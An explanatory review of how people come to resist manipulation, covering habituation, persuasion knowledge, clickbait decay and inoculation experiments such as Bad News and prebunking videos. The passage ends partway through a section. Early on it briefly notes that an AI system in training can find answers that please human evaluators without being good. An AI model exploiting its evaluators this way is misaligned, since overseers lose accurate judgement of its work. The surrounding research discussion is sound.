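# Human adaptation to manipulation: inoculation, habituation and the decay of exploits against people

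## How people come to resist manipulation: the terms and the question

Human adaptation to manipulation is the process by which people stop responding to tricks that once worked on them. Psychologists, marketing researchers and computer-security researchers have each studied parts of it, often under different names.

People can come to resist a trick, but many of the machines that sort and judge things can't do so on their own. A trained classifier, a program that has learned from examples to put items into categories, stores what it learned as numbers called weights. Once its developers freeze the weights, the program makes the same error each time it gets the same input, and it improves only when someone retrains it. A person who falls for a trick may be bored with it or angry about it a few days later, or may have read a warning.

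This matters wherever someone tries to influence other people's judgment, including, more recently, in artificial intelligence. Developers train and rank AI systems using the judgments of human evaluators, and a system in training can find answers that please evaluators without being good. If evaluators learn, they may stop being misled by some of these answers without outside help, but the system producing the answers keeps changing too.

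Doctorow (2018), in *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention*, illustrates the human half of the contrast with an old painted advertisement, "Use Pear's Soap". He infers that such slogans must once have sold soap because so many appear on old walls and in old magazines. He argues that people then stopped responding through repetition, disappointment and experience, and that sellers moved on to stronger methods. He gives no measurements, and the three causes differ enough to need separate treatment.

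### Exploits and their decay

An exploit is a message, format or tactic that reliably changes people's judgment or behaviour for reasons other than its merits. Exploit decay is the decline in an exploit's effect on a population as people encounter it, hear about it or receive protection against it.

Clickbait is an everyday example, since it gets people to click out of curiosity whether or not the story is worth reading. The American website Upworthy, which started in March 2012, grew very fast on headlines that left out the one fact a reader would want. *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes a 2013 headline about a boy who makes anti-Muslim comments in front of an American soldier, which ends "The soldier's reply: priceless."

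Upworthy tested its headlines by showing different visitors different headlines for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these randomised trials, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million showings. They were mainly interested in emotional wording, but their statistical model also included the age of the site when each story appeared. Later stories drew fewer clicks per showing. For each standard deviation increase in site age, the odds of a click were about 27 per cent lower (coefficient −0.309). By comparison, a standard deviation increase in negative words raised the odds by 1.5 per cent.

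Robertson and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the headlines worked best while the practice was new to readers. They may be right, but site age was only a control variable in their model and was not randomised, and the audience and the choice of stories could have changed over the same months. A format can also become less effective on one site while publishers elsewhere are still adopting it. Researchers writing in the Max Planck Society's *Journalism* found that online headlines have grown steadily longer and use more of the pronouns and question words typical of clickbait.

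The definition of exploit decay refers to a population because averages hide the people who remain susceptible. Doctorow's example is the slot machine, which most people find compelling at first and soon find dull, while a small minority never tire of it. That minority spends enough to support the industry, so an exploit can stop working on most people and remain profitable.

### Four routes to resistance

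Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It requires neither an understanding of the stimulus nor a brain. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, describes the plant *Mimosa*, which closes its leaflets when touched but reopens them if the touching continues, and the single-celled *Stentor*, whose contractions weaken in the same way. The standard list of habituation's properties comes from two papers published in 1966 and 1970. *Habituation revisited* (2009) updates that list, following a meeting of specialists in August 2007.

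Two properties matter most for exploits. The response recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while, and the decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a new one of the same kind gets a stronger response than the familiar one. An advertiser whose slogan is getting less response can therefore stop using it for a while or reword it. Other items on the list qualify this. The response falls faster when repetition is frequent or after several rounds of repetition and recovery, and a very intense stimulus may produce no decline. A strong, different stimulus can also revive the response to the old one.

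Gershman accounts for most of the list with a single formula. He supposes that an organism responds in proportion to the probability that whatever lies behind a signal is strong enough to matter:

response = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ)

Here x̂ is the organism's estimate of the signal's underlying strength, σ is its uncertainty about that estimate, ψ is the threshold above which the signal counts as dangerous or important, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose the estimate is one unit below the threshold. With an uncertainty of 2, the response is Φ(−0.5), or about 31 per cent. Repetition reduces the uncertainty, and when it reaches 0.5 the response is Φ(−2), or about 2 per cent. During a pause the uncertainty grows again and the response returns. If the estimate is above the threshold, repetition strengthens the response, which psychologists call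 sensitisation.

On this account, habituation is a way of ignoring what has so far proved harmless, and it works the same way on a warning label as on a jingle. It may also depend on place. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, model the part of habituation that lasts from one session to the next as an association between the stimulus and its surroundings. If they are right, an old trick could regain some force when people meet it somewhere new.

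Learning from being burned requires a bad outcome as well as exposure. A person acts on a message, comes off worse, connects the loss with the message and acts differently next time. Clickbait suits this kind of learning unusually well because the disappointment follows the click almost at once. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) explains that readers cannot judge an article before reading it, so a headline can win a click for a worthless story, but they do judge it as they read. Two people who see the same hundred headlines might both habituate to them, but only one who clicks can learn from the stories. What that reader learns depends on what they blame, which could be the headline's wording, the site or online news in general.

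Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about how and why others try to persuade them, and about how to cope with it. Friestad and Wright (1994) introduced the idea in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objecting that theories of persuasion had left out what the targets know. *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* divides this knowledge into beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, about whether the tactics work and are fair, and about one's own goals and tactics in coping with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, define it more narrowly as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, plus their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by them.

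In the model, learning about a persuasion tactic changes what the tactic means to people. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a sanitary inspection grade. A diner who knows why sellers leave things out may see the gap as concealment and hold it against the restaurant, while one who doesn't may take it for a glitch. This knowledge need not make people hostile, since someone who understands selling can also recognise a fair offer. But *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how a negative reaction to one tactic can become a stereotype such as "all advertising is untruthful". According to the same review, persuasion knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, though even young children have some, and people can apply it without being aware of it.

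People can also gain persuasion knowledge second-hand, from a friend, a news report or a lesson. Inoculation deliberately supplies this knowledge by showing people a weakened and refuted form of a manipulation before they encounter the full version.

The remaining route is protection by institutions, which may not make people any better at resisting manipulation themselves. Facebook measured how long users spent on the stories they clicked, and in November 2013 it began to demote stories that users left quickly. Upworthy, which had reached more than 80 million visitors a month, had 20 million by November 2014, according to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines*. Facebook added a classifier for clickbait in 2016 and refined it in 2017. Before the refinement, the most successful headlines that withheld information collected millions of shares. Afterwards, only two such headlines passed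 200,000. Publishers also changed their headlines. In the spring of 2017, the most effective format on Facebook used the words "will make you" to promise an emotional effect.

Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, name four ways a society can intervene: law and ethics, technology, education, and the behavioural sciences. The institutional route includes laws, filters and customs, such as a family's rule never to give bank details over the telephone. Education mostly works by adding to persuasion knowledge. Kozyreva and colleagues warn that platforms' technical measures depend heavily on the companies' goodwill and often come only after public pressure.

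The routes lead to different expectations about what happens when circumstances change, and those differences help to tell them apart.

| Route | What sets it off | If the trick returns after a long pause | If the trick returns in a new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repetition alone | It regains at least part of its effect | It works better the less it resembles the old form |
| Being burned | A loss that the person connects with the trick | It works on those who have forgotten the loss | It depends on what the person blamed |
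| Persuasion knowledge | An understanding of the tactic | It fails while the knowledge lasts | It fails if the person recognises the tactic |
| Institutions | Action by a third party | It works if the filter or rule has gone | It works until the institution catches up |

Real cases mix these causes. Upworthy's readers may have grown bored, felt cheated and worked out the formula while Facebook was cutting off the site's supply of visitors. The click rates in the archive help a little in separating Facebook's effect from the readers' reactions, because they measure clicks per showing. A drop in visitors would not lower them directly, though Facebook's change may have altered which people still came.

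### Discernment and response bias

A person who starts rejecting more manipulative messages may have become better at spotting them, or may be rejecting more messages of every kind. Discernment is the ability to tell manipulative or false items from honest or true ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call items false, or to call them true, regardless of which they are. Researchers can measure the two separately using signal detection theory, which began in the psychology of the senses.

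In a hypothetical test with 100 honest and 100 manipulative items, people flag the ones they think are manipulative. The hit rate is the share of manipulative items they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest items they flag. Ann and Ben start with the same scores. Ann then learns to tell the two kinds of item apart, while Ben only becomes more distrustful.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Right answers out of 200 | Discernment (d′) | Response bias (c) |
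|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 60% | 40% | 120 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Ann, after | 80% | 20% | 160 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben, after | 80% | 63% | 117 | 0.51 | +0.59 |

The last two columns use the z-score of each rate, which is its position on a standard normal curve. Discernment, d′, is the z-score of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate. Bias, c, is the average of the two z-scores, with the sign set so that a positive value means a lean towards answering "false", as in *Misinformation effects in an online sample*. Ben's d′ has not changed. He has 20 more hits but also 23 more false alarms, so he gets slightly fewer answers right than before.

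A test with only manipulative items would give Ann and Ben the same score. In *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, Wasike (2026) trained some participants to detect clickbait, gave others placebo training, and tested both groups before and after. Training improved detection when he counted the clickbait headlines alone, but not when he counted ordinary headlines as well. The trained participants seem more like Ben than Ann, although the first test had only ten headlines, and a test that short could easily miss a small gain in discernment.

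Labels vary between papers. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* uses "sensitivity" for what this report calls discernment. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, a "hit" is a true item that someone accepts, so a high hit rate there does not show that people catch manipulation.

How bad Ben's strategy is depends on how many of the messages he receives are manipulative. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 are. Ann and Ben both catch 8 of the 10, but Ann wrongly flags 198 of the 990 honest messages and Ben flags about 624. Blanket distrust would work well enough for Ben if nearly all his messages were manipulative and the few honest ones mattered little.

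### What to look for in each case

People can learn from being manipulated only if they get feedback showing that it happened. The reader of a clickbait story finds out within moments that it was poor, but someone who accepts a well-made falsehood may never find out, or may find out too late to connect the loss to its cause. Habituation can occur without this feedback, and a warning from someone else can replace it.

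The speed of learning is easiest to express as a half-life, which is the time an exploit takes to lose half its effect or a protective treatment takes to lose half its benefit. People are better off when exploits have short half-lives and treatments have long ones. Neither figure means much unless we also know how fast optimizers find new exploits. An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores best with people, from an advertiser running tests to an AI model in training. Upworthy, for example, commonly required its editors to propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising on its visitors. A further question is whether people can learn as fast as automated search finds new exploits.

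People who learn to resist one tactic may also resist tactics they have not met. Researchers call this cross-protection when it follows a protective treatment. A reader who has learned to distrust one phrase in headlines can still be misled by a different one. Learning to distrust all headlines would protect the reader against the new phrase, but the reader would then distrust honest headlines too.

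Defence has drawbacks even for *Mimosa* and *Stentor*. Gershman notes that a plant with closed leaflets gives up photosynthesis and a contracted *Stentor* gives up feeding, so they do better to respond only to real threats. People who guard against manipulation spend time checking, turn down some good offers and ignore some true warnings. Honest senders also lose out when Ben wrongly flags a message they had reason to send.

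## Inoculation against misinformation

The American psychologist William McGuire proposed that a mild dose of persuasion can protect people against a stronger one, and he tested the idea in the early 1960s. He chose what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely accepted that his subjects had probably never heard anyone attack them, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal.

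In the first experiment, which McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961, some subjects read arguments for a truism, and others read arguments against it together with refutations. Both groups later read a strong attack on the truism, and the experimenters measured how far they still agreed with the truism. The attack had less effect on those who had read the refuted arguments than on those who had read only supporting ones, according to *Sixty years later*, a replication of the experiment by Fransen, Mollen and colleagues.

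McGuire reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, so someone who holds a truism has had no practice defending it. He compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no immunity. Supporting arguments do little good because they seem obvious to the reader. A weak attack shows the reader that the belief can be challenged, and its refutation supplies an answer.

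Truisms suited the theory because subjects began in near-total agreement with them and had heard no arguments against them. Modern misinformation often concerns questions people have argued about for years. Researchers now inoculate people on disputed questions too, and they call it therapeutic inoculation when people have already seen the misinformation.

### The parts of a treatment

A modern treatment has two parts. People first get a forewarning that someone may try to mislead them, which should make them feel threatened enough to want to defend themselves. They then get a pre-emptive refutation, in which they see a weakened example of the deception and an explanation of what is wrong with it. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested the main forms of this treatment in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

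A treatment is passive if people only read or watch it, and active if they have to produce something, such as a counter-argument or a misleading post. It is issue-based if it deals with a particular claim. For example, Maertens and colleagues used a text that warns readers about a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether people are causing global warming. Technique-based inoculation deals with a way of misleading people, whatever the subject.

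Technique-based treatments have become popular partly because a message can mislead without being false. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, give the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was literally true but implied, without evidence at the time, that the vaccine had killed him. The story was the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021. A fact-checker would find no false statement to correct, but a reader who had learned how a sequence of events can be presented as cause and effect might notice the technique.

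The drawback of inoculation is that spotting a manipulation technique doesn't show whether a claim is true. Both true and false headlines can be frightening or calm. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) found that inoculation improved people's judgement of accuracy only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy.

The best-known active treatment is the online game Bad News, which the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed. Players play someone who makes and spreads fake news on a simulated Twitter, and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They learn six techniques by using them: impersonating a well-known person or organisation, writing posts that provoke fear or anger, deepening an existing quarrel between two groups, spreading a conspiracy theory, discrediting critics by attacking them personally, and trolling (baiting people to get a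 reaction). The examples are deliberately silly so that players see how a technique works without coming to believe the message.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Maertens and colleagues found that people who had just played Bad News rated misleading posts as less reliable than a control group did, by 0.78 standard deviations. This measure is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But a player who had simply become more distrustful, like Ben in the earlier example, would also give misleading posts lower ratings.

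Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used signal detection theory to re-analyse five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They found that players had become more inclined to call every item false and, where the true and false items were comparable, no better at telling them apart.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from much more data. It re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in a single statistical model. Both games and videos improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more sceptical or more credulous overall. This is the strongest evidence that inoculation does what its supporters claim. However, some of its authors have a stake in the result. Van der Linden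 helped to create Bad News, and he and Stephan Lewandowsky had earlier published tests of inoculation videos.

Other reviews can't settle the matter because they measure different outcomes. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants and reports that inoculation lowers the credibility of misleading content (d = 0.35) and people's stated willingness to share it (d = 0.23). Neither figure reflects how people treated honest content. Lu and colleagues (2023) included honest content and found a smaller effect of 0.20 on discernment.

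Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation videos in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*. Google, its Jigsaw unit and Moonshot, a non-profit that works on online harms, developed the videos for a campaign before the European elections of June 2024. Several of the researchers work for Jigsaw or Moonshot. About three months after the elections, they surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 or over. Participants watched a video about scapegoating, taking information out of context or discrediting opponents, except for a control group, which watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career.

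Participants then judged a mixture of manipulative and neutral items. One manipulative item blamed teenagers' online shopping addiction for the failure of local businesses, and its neutral counterpart gave the share of Americans with a shopping addiction. Participants rated how manipulative each item was from 1 to 7 and chose which tactic it used. The right answer for neutral items was "None of the above".

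The 50-second videos widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral items by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 of a point. Ratings of neutral items did not change, so the videos improved discernment, though only very slightly. Only one of the three 20-second versions produced a significant gain on this measure. When the researchers analysed the surveys separately, they found improvements in five of the twelve countries.

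The results were less favourable when participants had to choose which tactic an item used. Viewers of the long videos identified more of the manipulative items correctly (d = 0.21 to 0.36), but also wrongly found tactics in more of the neutral ones (d = 0.13 to 0.20). For the scapegoating video, a rough conversion using the published standard deviations gives about 14 percentage points more correct identifications and about 8 points more false alarms.

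Biddlestone and colleagues nevertheless report that the long videos improved "technique discernment" by 0.20 to 0.38 standard deviations. They define this score as the percentage of manipulative items a person labelled correctly minus the percentage of neutral items the person correctly left unlabelled. Someone with perfect answers would therefore score 0, while someone who labelled every item as scapegoating would score 100 for that technique. The published averages fit this formula. For scapegoating, 52.9 minus 44.5 is 8.4, and the reported score is 8.5. Because the score rises when people wrongly label more neutral items, the increase isn't evidence of better discernment.

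The researchers suggest that unfamiliar wrong answers in the multiple-choice list may have confused people, and they note that the neutral items formed an unreliable scale. Both points could be true, but learning the name of a tactic still seems to make some people apply it too freely, at least when a questionnaire lists it as an option.

### Tests on social media

People in an experiment watch an inoculation video because the researchers ask them to, and then answer questions about it. On social media they may scroll past it, and its value depends on how they respond to posts that nobody has marked as a test.

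*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos in the laboratory and then as advertisements on YouTube. In the laboratory, the videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. On YouTube, the researchers assigned users at random and sent them a short quiz within 24 hours. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in correct answers at about 5 to 10 per cent. Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw co-wrote the YouTube study, and Google's campaigns have since shown the videos to very large audiences. During the 2024 European campaign, Google's own surveys on YouTube found an average improvement of only 1.53 per cent.

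An Instagram trial by van der Linden and colleagues produced a far larger figure. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. It used the example of an invented headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the treated users who answered a poll identified the manipulation in another invented headline, against 38 per cent of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 per cent. During the first poll, treated users clicked a link to learn more about inoculation in 0.31 per cent of showings, against 0.11 per cent for the control group. Jigsaw funded the trial, and three of the five authors work for Reality Team, the American organisation that helped to design the video.

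The design leaves other explanations open. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers split them by birth month, placing those born in April, July or October in the control group. This split would have made the groups fairly comparable, but the researchers polled only those treated users who had watched at least half of the video, about 12 per cent of the people it reached, and applied no such filter to the control group. People who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at recognising it, or more interested in the question.

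The test had one question with two possible answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma" (pretending that only two choices exist). Each group supplied 403 answers, from around 1 per cent or fewer of the users polled. The control group did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the wording or the headline led many people to the wrong answer. The test included no honest headline, so it could not show whether the video had also made people suspicious of honest news. Treated users may also have learned little more than which label goes with a frightening headline.

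The five-month result needs the same caution. The researchers could not tell whether the same people had answered again, and the treated group had shrunk to 244 answers while the control group had grown to 432. Both groups did six or seven percentage points better than before, although the control group had seen no video. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson about a single technique is easy to remember. That may explain why the difference between the groups did not shrink in five months, but we would also expect this if the groups had differed from the start.

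In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) measured what people posted and shared, which the YouTube and Instagram studies did not. They ran two campaigns on Twitter (now X), in September 2021 and September 2022. They compiled a list of 967,640 accounts that followed people whose posts volunteer fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. They aimed a 30-second video about emotional language at half of these accounts and a video about children's learning at the other half. Then they compared the two groups on the emotions in their posts and the reliability of the news sites they linked to.

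The researchers found no consistent difference between the groups. In the first campaign, 0.47 per cent of the posts with links in each group linked to unreliable sites. However, because of Twitter's privacy rules, the advertisements went to only about 30 per cent of the accounts on each list, and only about a quarter of those users saw a video. The treatment could therefore have reached at most 7.5 per cent of the people whose posts were analysed, and the researchers could not tell which ones.

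If the video had cut links to unreliable sites by 10 per cent among the people who saw it, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75 per cent, from 0.47 to about 0.466 per cent of posts. Ordinary variation would hide a change of that size. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the video has no effect.

When they compared posts from before and after the campaign began, some differences were statistically significant, but the results changed, and sometimes reversed, depending on whether they looked at a few hours, a day or the whole period. A researcher who chose the time window after seeing the data could therefore have reported a spurious success or failure.

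| Trial | Groups | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2022 | Users assigned at random | Naming the technique in a headline within 24 hours | About 5 to 10 per cent better |
| YouTube campaign before the 2024 elections, as Biddlestone and colleagues report it | Google's own user surveys | Google's measure of improvement | 1.53 per cent better on average |
| Instagram, van der Linden and colleagues | Viewers of half the video against unfiltered users with other birth months | One question with two answers | 21 points better, and 22 after five months |
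| Twitter/X, Roozenbeek and colleagues | Two lists of accounts, with at most 7.5 per cent treated | Emotion in posts and reliability of links | No consistent difference |

Even a perfect experiment might find little change in sharing. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that most people share no misinformation, and that many who do act from habit or political loyalty. A lesson in recognising manipulation can help only the few who would otherwise share misleading content by mistake, and only if they see that content while they still remember the lesson. An earlier quiz about spotting internet trolls did change behaviour for a week, but its players retweeted less of everything, which looks more like general distrust than better judgement.

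### How fast protection fades

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 11,759 participants to find out how long inoculation lasts. In the climate petition experiment, people who saw the petition without first reading the inoculation text lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus from 84 to 80 per cent. People who saw it right after reading the text raised their estimate from 85 to 92 per cent, close to the correct figure of 97. Other groups saw the petition about eight or 29 days after reading the text. The table gives the difference between treated and untreated people in standard deviations.

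| Treatment | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and only about a quarter of the remainder in the next three weeks, so the half-life of its protection rose from about eight days to nearly seven weeks. For Bad News, the same calculation gives a half-life of five or six days, but this estimate is very uncertain because the study ended up with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. Maertens and colleagues compare the decline to the forgetting curve, in which people forget much of what they learn soon afterward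 and the rest more slowly.

The text's effect probably lasted partly because it prepared readers for the same petition they later saw, whereas players of Bad News had to apply general lessons to posts they had never seen. Maertens and colleagues also think a specific message is easier to remember and to connect with the attack.

The evidence on how long the video's effect lasts looks contradictory. In the experiment in the table, the video kept 78 per cent of its original effect after 29 days. However, Maertens and colleagues write in their general discussion that the effect of the videos lost significance within two weeks. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same video's effect on emotional language faded within 48 hours.

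A difference in method may account for much of this. In the experiment that found lasting protection, everyone took the test straight after the video and again a month later. In an earlier experiment, Maertens and colleagues tested separate groups at each point so that nobody took the test twice. They believe a test acts as a booster because people practise what they have learned. If they are right, the month-long figure applies to people who watched a video and then did an exercise on it, which few people who see an advertisement will do.

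To find out why protection fades, the researchers quizzed participants on the treatment's content and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Motivation is important in McGuire's theory because feeling threatened is supposed to prompt people to build their defences. But in all the experiments, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. Motivation seemed to help mainly by improving memory.

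About nine days after the first video, some participants watched a booster video that repeated the explanation of emotional language without the warning or the dramatic music. Others watched one that repeated the warning without the explanation. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with the explanation booster, 0.26 with the warning booster and 0.23 with no booster. The warning booster did not make people more motivated. Showing the original video again improved people's memory of the content, but the effect was 0.25, almost the same as with no booster.

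People who read the text a second time after eight days showed an effect of 0.48 at 29 days, compared with 0.28 for people who had read it once, but this difference was not statistically significant. A five-minute version of Bad News improved players' memory of the original game but did not detectably improve their ratings of misleading posts a month later. Better memory therefore did not reliably improve resistance, and the memory video is the only booster that looks clearly promising.

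Nearly half the participants in the text and game experiments, and 60 per cent in the experiment with video boosters, had dropped out by the final test. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than most people, so the figures may overstate the effects of all the treatments. Maertens and colleagues suggest that repeated boosters could slow forgetting further, as spaced revision does for students, but none of their participants received more than one.

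## Does resistance carry over to tactics people were not trained on?

Even while its protection lasts, training may protect people only against what it covered. Manipulators can change their claims, subject or method, and training that still works after one of these changes may fail after another.

The easiest transfer is to a new claim that uses a trained technique. Someone who has learned from Bad News how conspiracy stories work may recognise the pattern in a real post headed "Exposing the shadow 'elite' controlling the world". Protection can also spread to a related attitude that the treatment never mentioned. For example, a student who has practised resisting pressure to have unprotected sex may also resist pressure to binge drink. Transfer to a different known technique is harder, as when someone who has learned to spot when a speaker misquotes an opponent encounters a politician who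 answers every charge by accusing someone else.

The hardest case is a technique that nobody has catalogued. Any written example has already been catalogued, but an older technique can illustrate the problem. Kozyreva and colleagues describe "flooding", in which a government buries an awkward subject under trivial posts. They cite an estimate that the Chinese government posts about 448 million social-media comments a year, mainly to distract people from its failings. The comments don't argue with critics, so a reader who had learned to look for bad arguments would find little in them to recognise. To protect people against novel exploits, resistance would have to carry over to uncatalogued techniques, because an optimizer can use whatever works, whether or not it has a name.

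Researchers use inconsistent terms for these distinctions. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, use "umbrella protection" for resistance to new arguments on the same topic and "cross-protection" for resistance that spreads to related topics. Others treat the two terms as synonyms, or apply them to techniques instead of topics. A claim that inoculation gives cross-protection can therefore mean several things, most of which don't concern new techniques.

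### Umbrella protection in the older studies

McGuire's followers wanted to know whether a treatment had to refute the exact arguments that people would later hear. Zhou and Shen conclude from several decades of research that it does not. People who had read refutations of some arguments resisted different arguments on the same topic about as well as the ones they had seen refuted. This is useful because designers of treatments cannot predict every argument. However, the finding only covers new arguments against the same belief.

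Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012), in *Inoculation's efficacy with young adults' risky behaviors*, tested whether inoculation on one topic also protects attitudes on another. In a three-phase experiment with 120 participants, they inoculated young adults against pressure to have unprotected sex. The treatment also protected their attitudes to binge drinking, which it had not covered.

The sample was small and the two subjects are closely related. Someone who learns from the first lesson that "people will try to talk me into risky things" already knows most of what the second situation requires. The result suggests that resistance can spread among attitudes a person connects, but it does not show whether resistance carries over when the method of persuasion changes.

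Manipulators can also try again. *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?* (Ivanov, Pfau and Parker, 2009) describes an experiment with 433 participants in which inoculated people were exposed to more than one opposing message. Their protection weakened somewhat when a further attack followed the first.

### Two experiments with Bad News

Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) report figures on cross-protection between techniques in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*. They put questionnaires at the start and end of the game Bad News and collected players' answers between March and September 2020.

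In the first experiment, 1,216 players rated the reliability of nine posts from 1 to 7, before and after playing. Six were real examples of misinformation, each using one of the game's six techniques. The other three were a false post about the coronavirus and two honest news items. In the second experiment, 968 players rated accuracy instead of reliability. The false headlines came from earlier research and did not explicitly use any technique from the game.

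| What players rated | Mean before | Mean after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: misinformation, mostly using trained techniques | 2.58 | 2.22 | 0.37 lower |
| First experiment: honest news | 5.35 | 5.18 | 0.10 lower |
| First experiment: gap between the two | 2.78 | 2.96 | 0.10 wider |
| Second experiment: false headlines without those techniques | 2.52 | 2.41 | 0.10 lower |
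| Second experiment: true headlines | 4.58 | 4.58 | No change |
| Second experiment: gap between the two | 2.06 | 2.18 | 0.08 wider |

Roozenbeek and colleagues express the two main effects as percentages. In the first experiment, 64.4 per cent of the ratings of misinformation after the game were below the average rating from before it. In the second, the figure for false headlines was 54.0 per cent. We would expect about 50 per cent if the game had done nothing, so roughly 14 more ratings in every hundred fell below the earlier average for misinformation that used trained techniques, and four more for headlines that did not. Both percentages are what a normal curve gives for effect sizes of 0.37 and 0.10, so they add no further evidence.

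On these figures, roughly a quarter of the protection seems to carry over. But in the first experiment, ratings of honest posts also fell, by 0.17 of a point, about half as much as ratings of misinformation. Discernment, measured as the gap between ratings of honest and misleading posts, improved by only 0.10 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second, so the gain was similarly small whether or not the false items used techniques from the game.

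That comparison is rough. The first experiment had only two honest posts, and trust fell significantly for only one of them, about Brexit. Roozenbeek and colleagues also point out that the experiments asked different questions about different items. But the same objections apply to comparing 0.37 with 0.10.

### Could the small gain be general suspicion?

The second experiment allows a better check on suspicion because it had as many true headlines as false ones. The researchers divided the headlines into two sets, A and B, each with four true and four false. One group of players rated set A before the game and set B afterwards, and the other group did the reverse.

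Ratings of true headlines fell by 0.27 of a point in the group that started with set A and rose by 0.32 in the other group, mostly because set A's true headlines were more believable to begin with. Taken alone, the first result would misleadingly suggest growing cynicism, and the second growing trust. A fairer test compares ratings of the same headlines by people who had not yet played and people who had.

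| Headlines | Rated before playing | Rated after playing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, false | 2.66 | 2.41 | −0.25 |
| Set A, true | 4.77 | 4.68 | −0.09 |
| Set B, false | 2.36 | 2.40 | +0.04 |
| Set B, true | 4.36 | 4.50 | +0.14 |

General suspicion should have lowered all four averages, but the average rating of set B's true headlines rose slightly, though neither change for true headlines was statistically significant. The small gain in discernment therefore doesn't seem to come from general suspicion.

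The gain is also fragile. In the table, only the false headlines in set A lost credibility. For those in set B, the researchers' statistical test ruled out an effect as large as 0.20. The overall figure of 0.10 depends on four headlines, and a different four might have produced no effect. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of headlines may have affected the result, and that nobody had checked beforehand how well the sets measured what they were meant to.

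There was also no control group. Players answered the same kind of questionnaire twice, and they might have grown more careful the second time even without playing the game. In the first experiment, players who had trusted misinformation most at the start improved most. This could be because the game helps those who need it, or because people with unusually high first scores tend to score closer to the average the next time anyway. The players had also chosen to play a game about fake news and answer questions about it, and about half were under 30.

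A larger problem, even if we accept the second experiment's result, is that a false headline without a listed technique is not an example of a new technique. It may just be a false statement that a player doubts because it is implausible, whereas a new exploit uses a trick that works partly because people don't recognise it. The researchers themselves leave open, for later work, whether a lesson on conspiracy theories, for example, protects people against impersonation.

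### Six videos and the tactics they left out

Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, came closer to that test. They made six short videos, randomly assigned people to watch one of them or a control video about freezer burn, and asked everyone to rate how manipulative invented social-media posts were. Each manipulative post had an honest counterpart on the same topic. Participants rated posts for the tactic in their video and for two other tactics.

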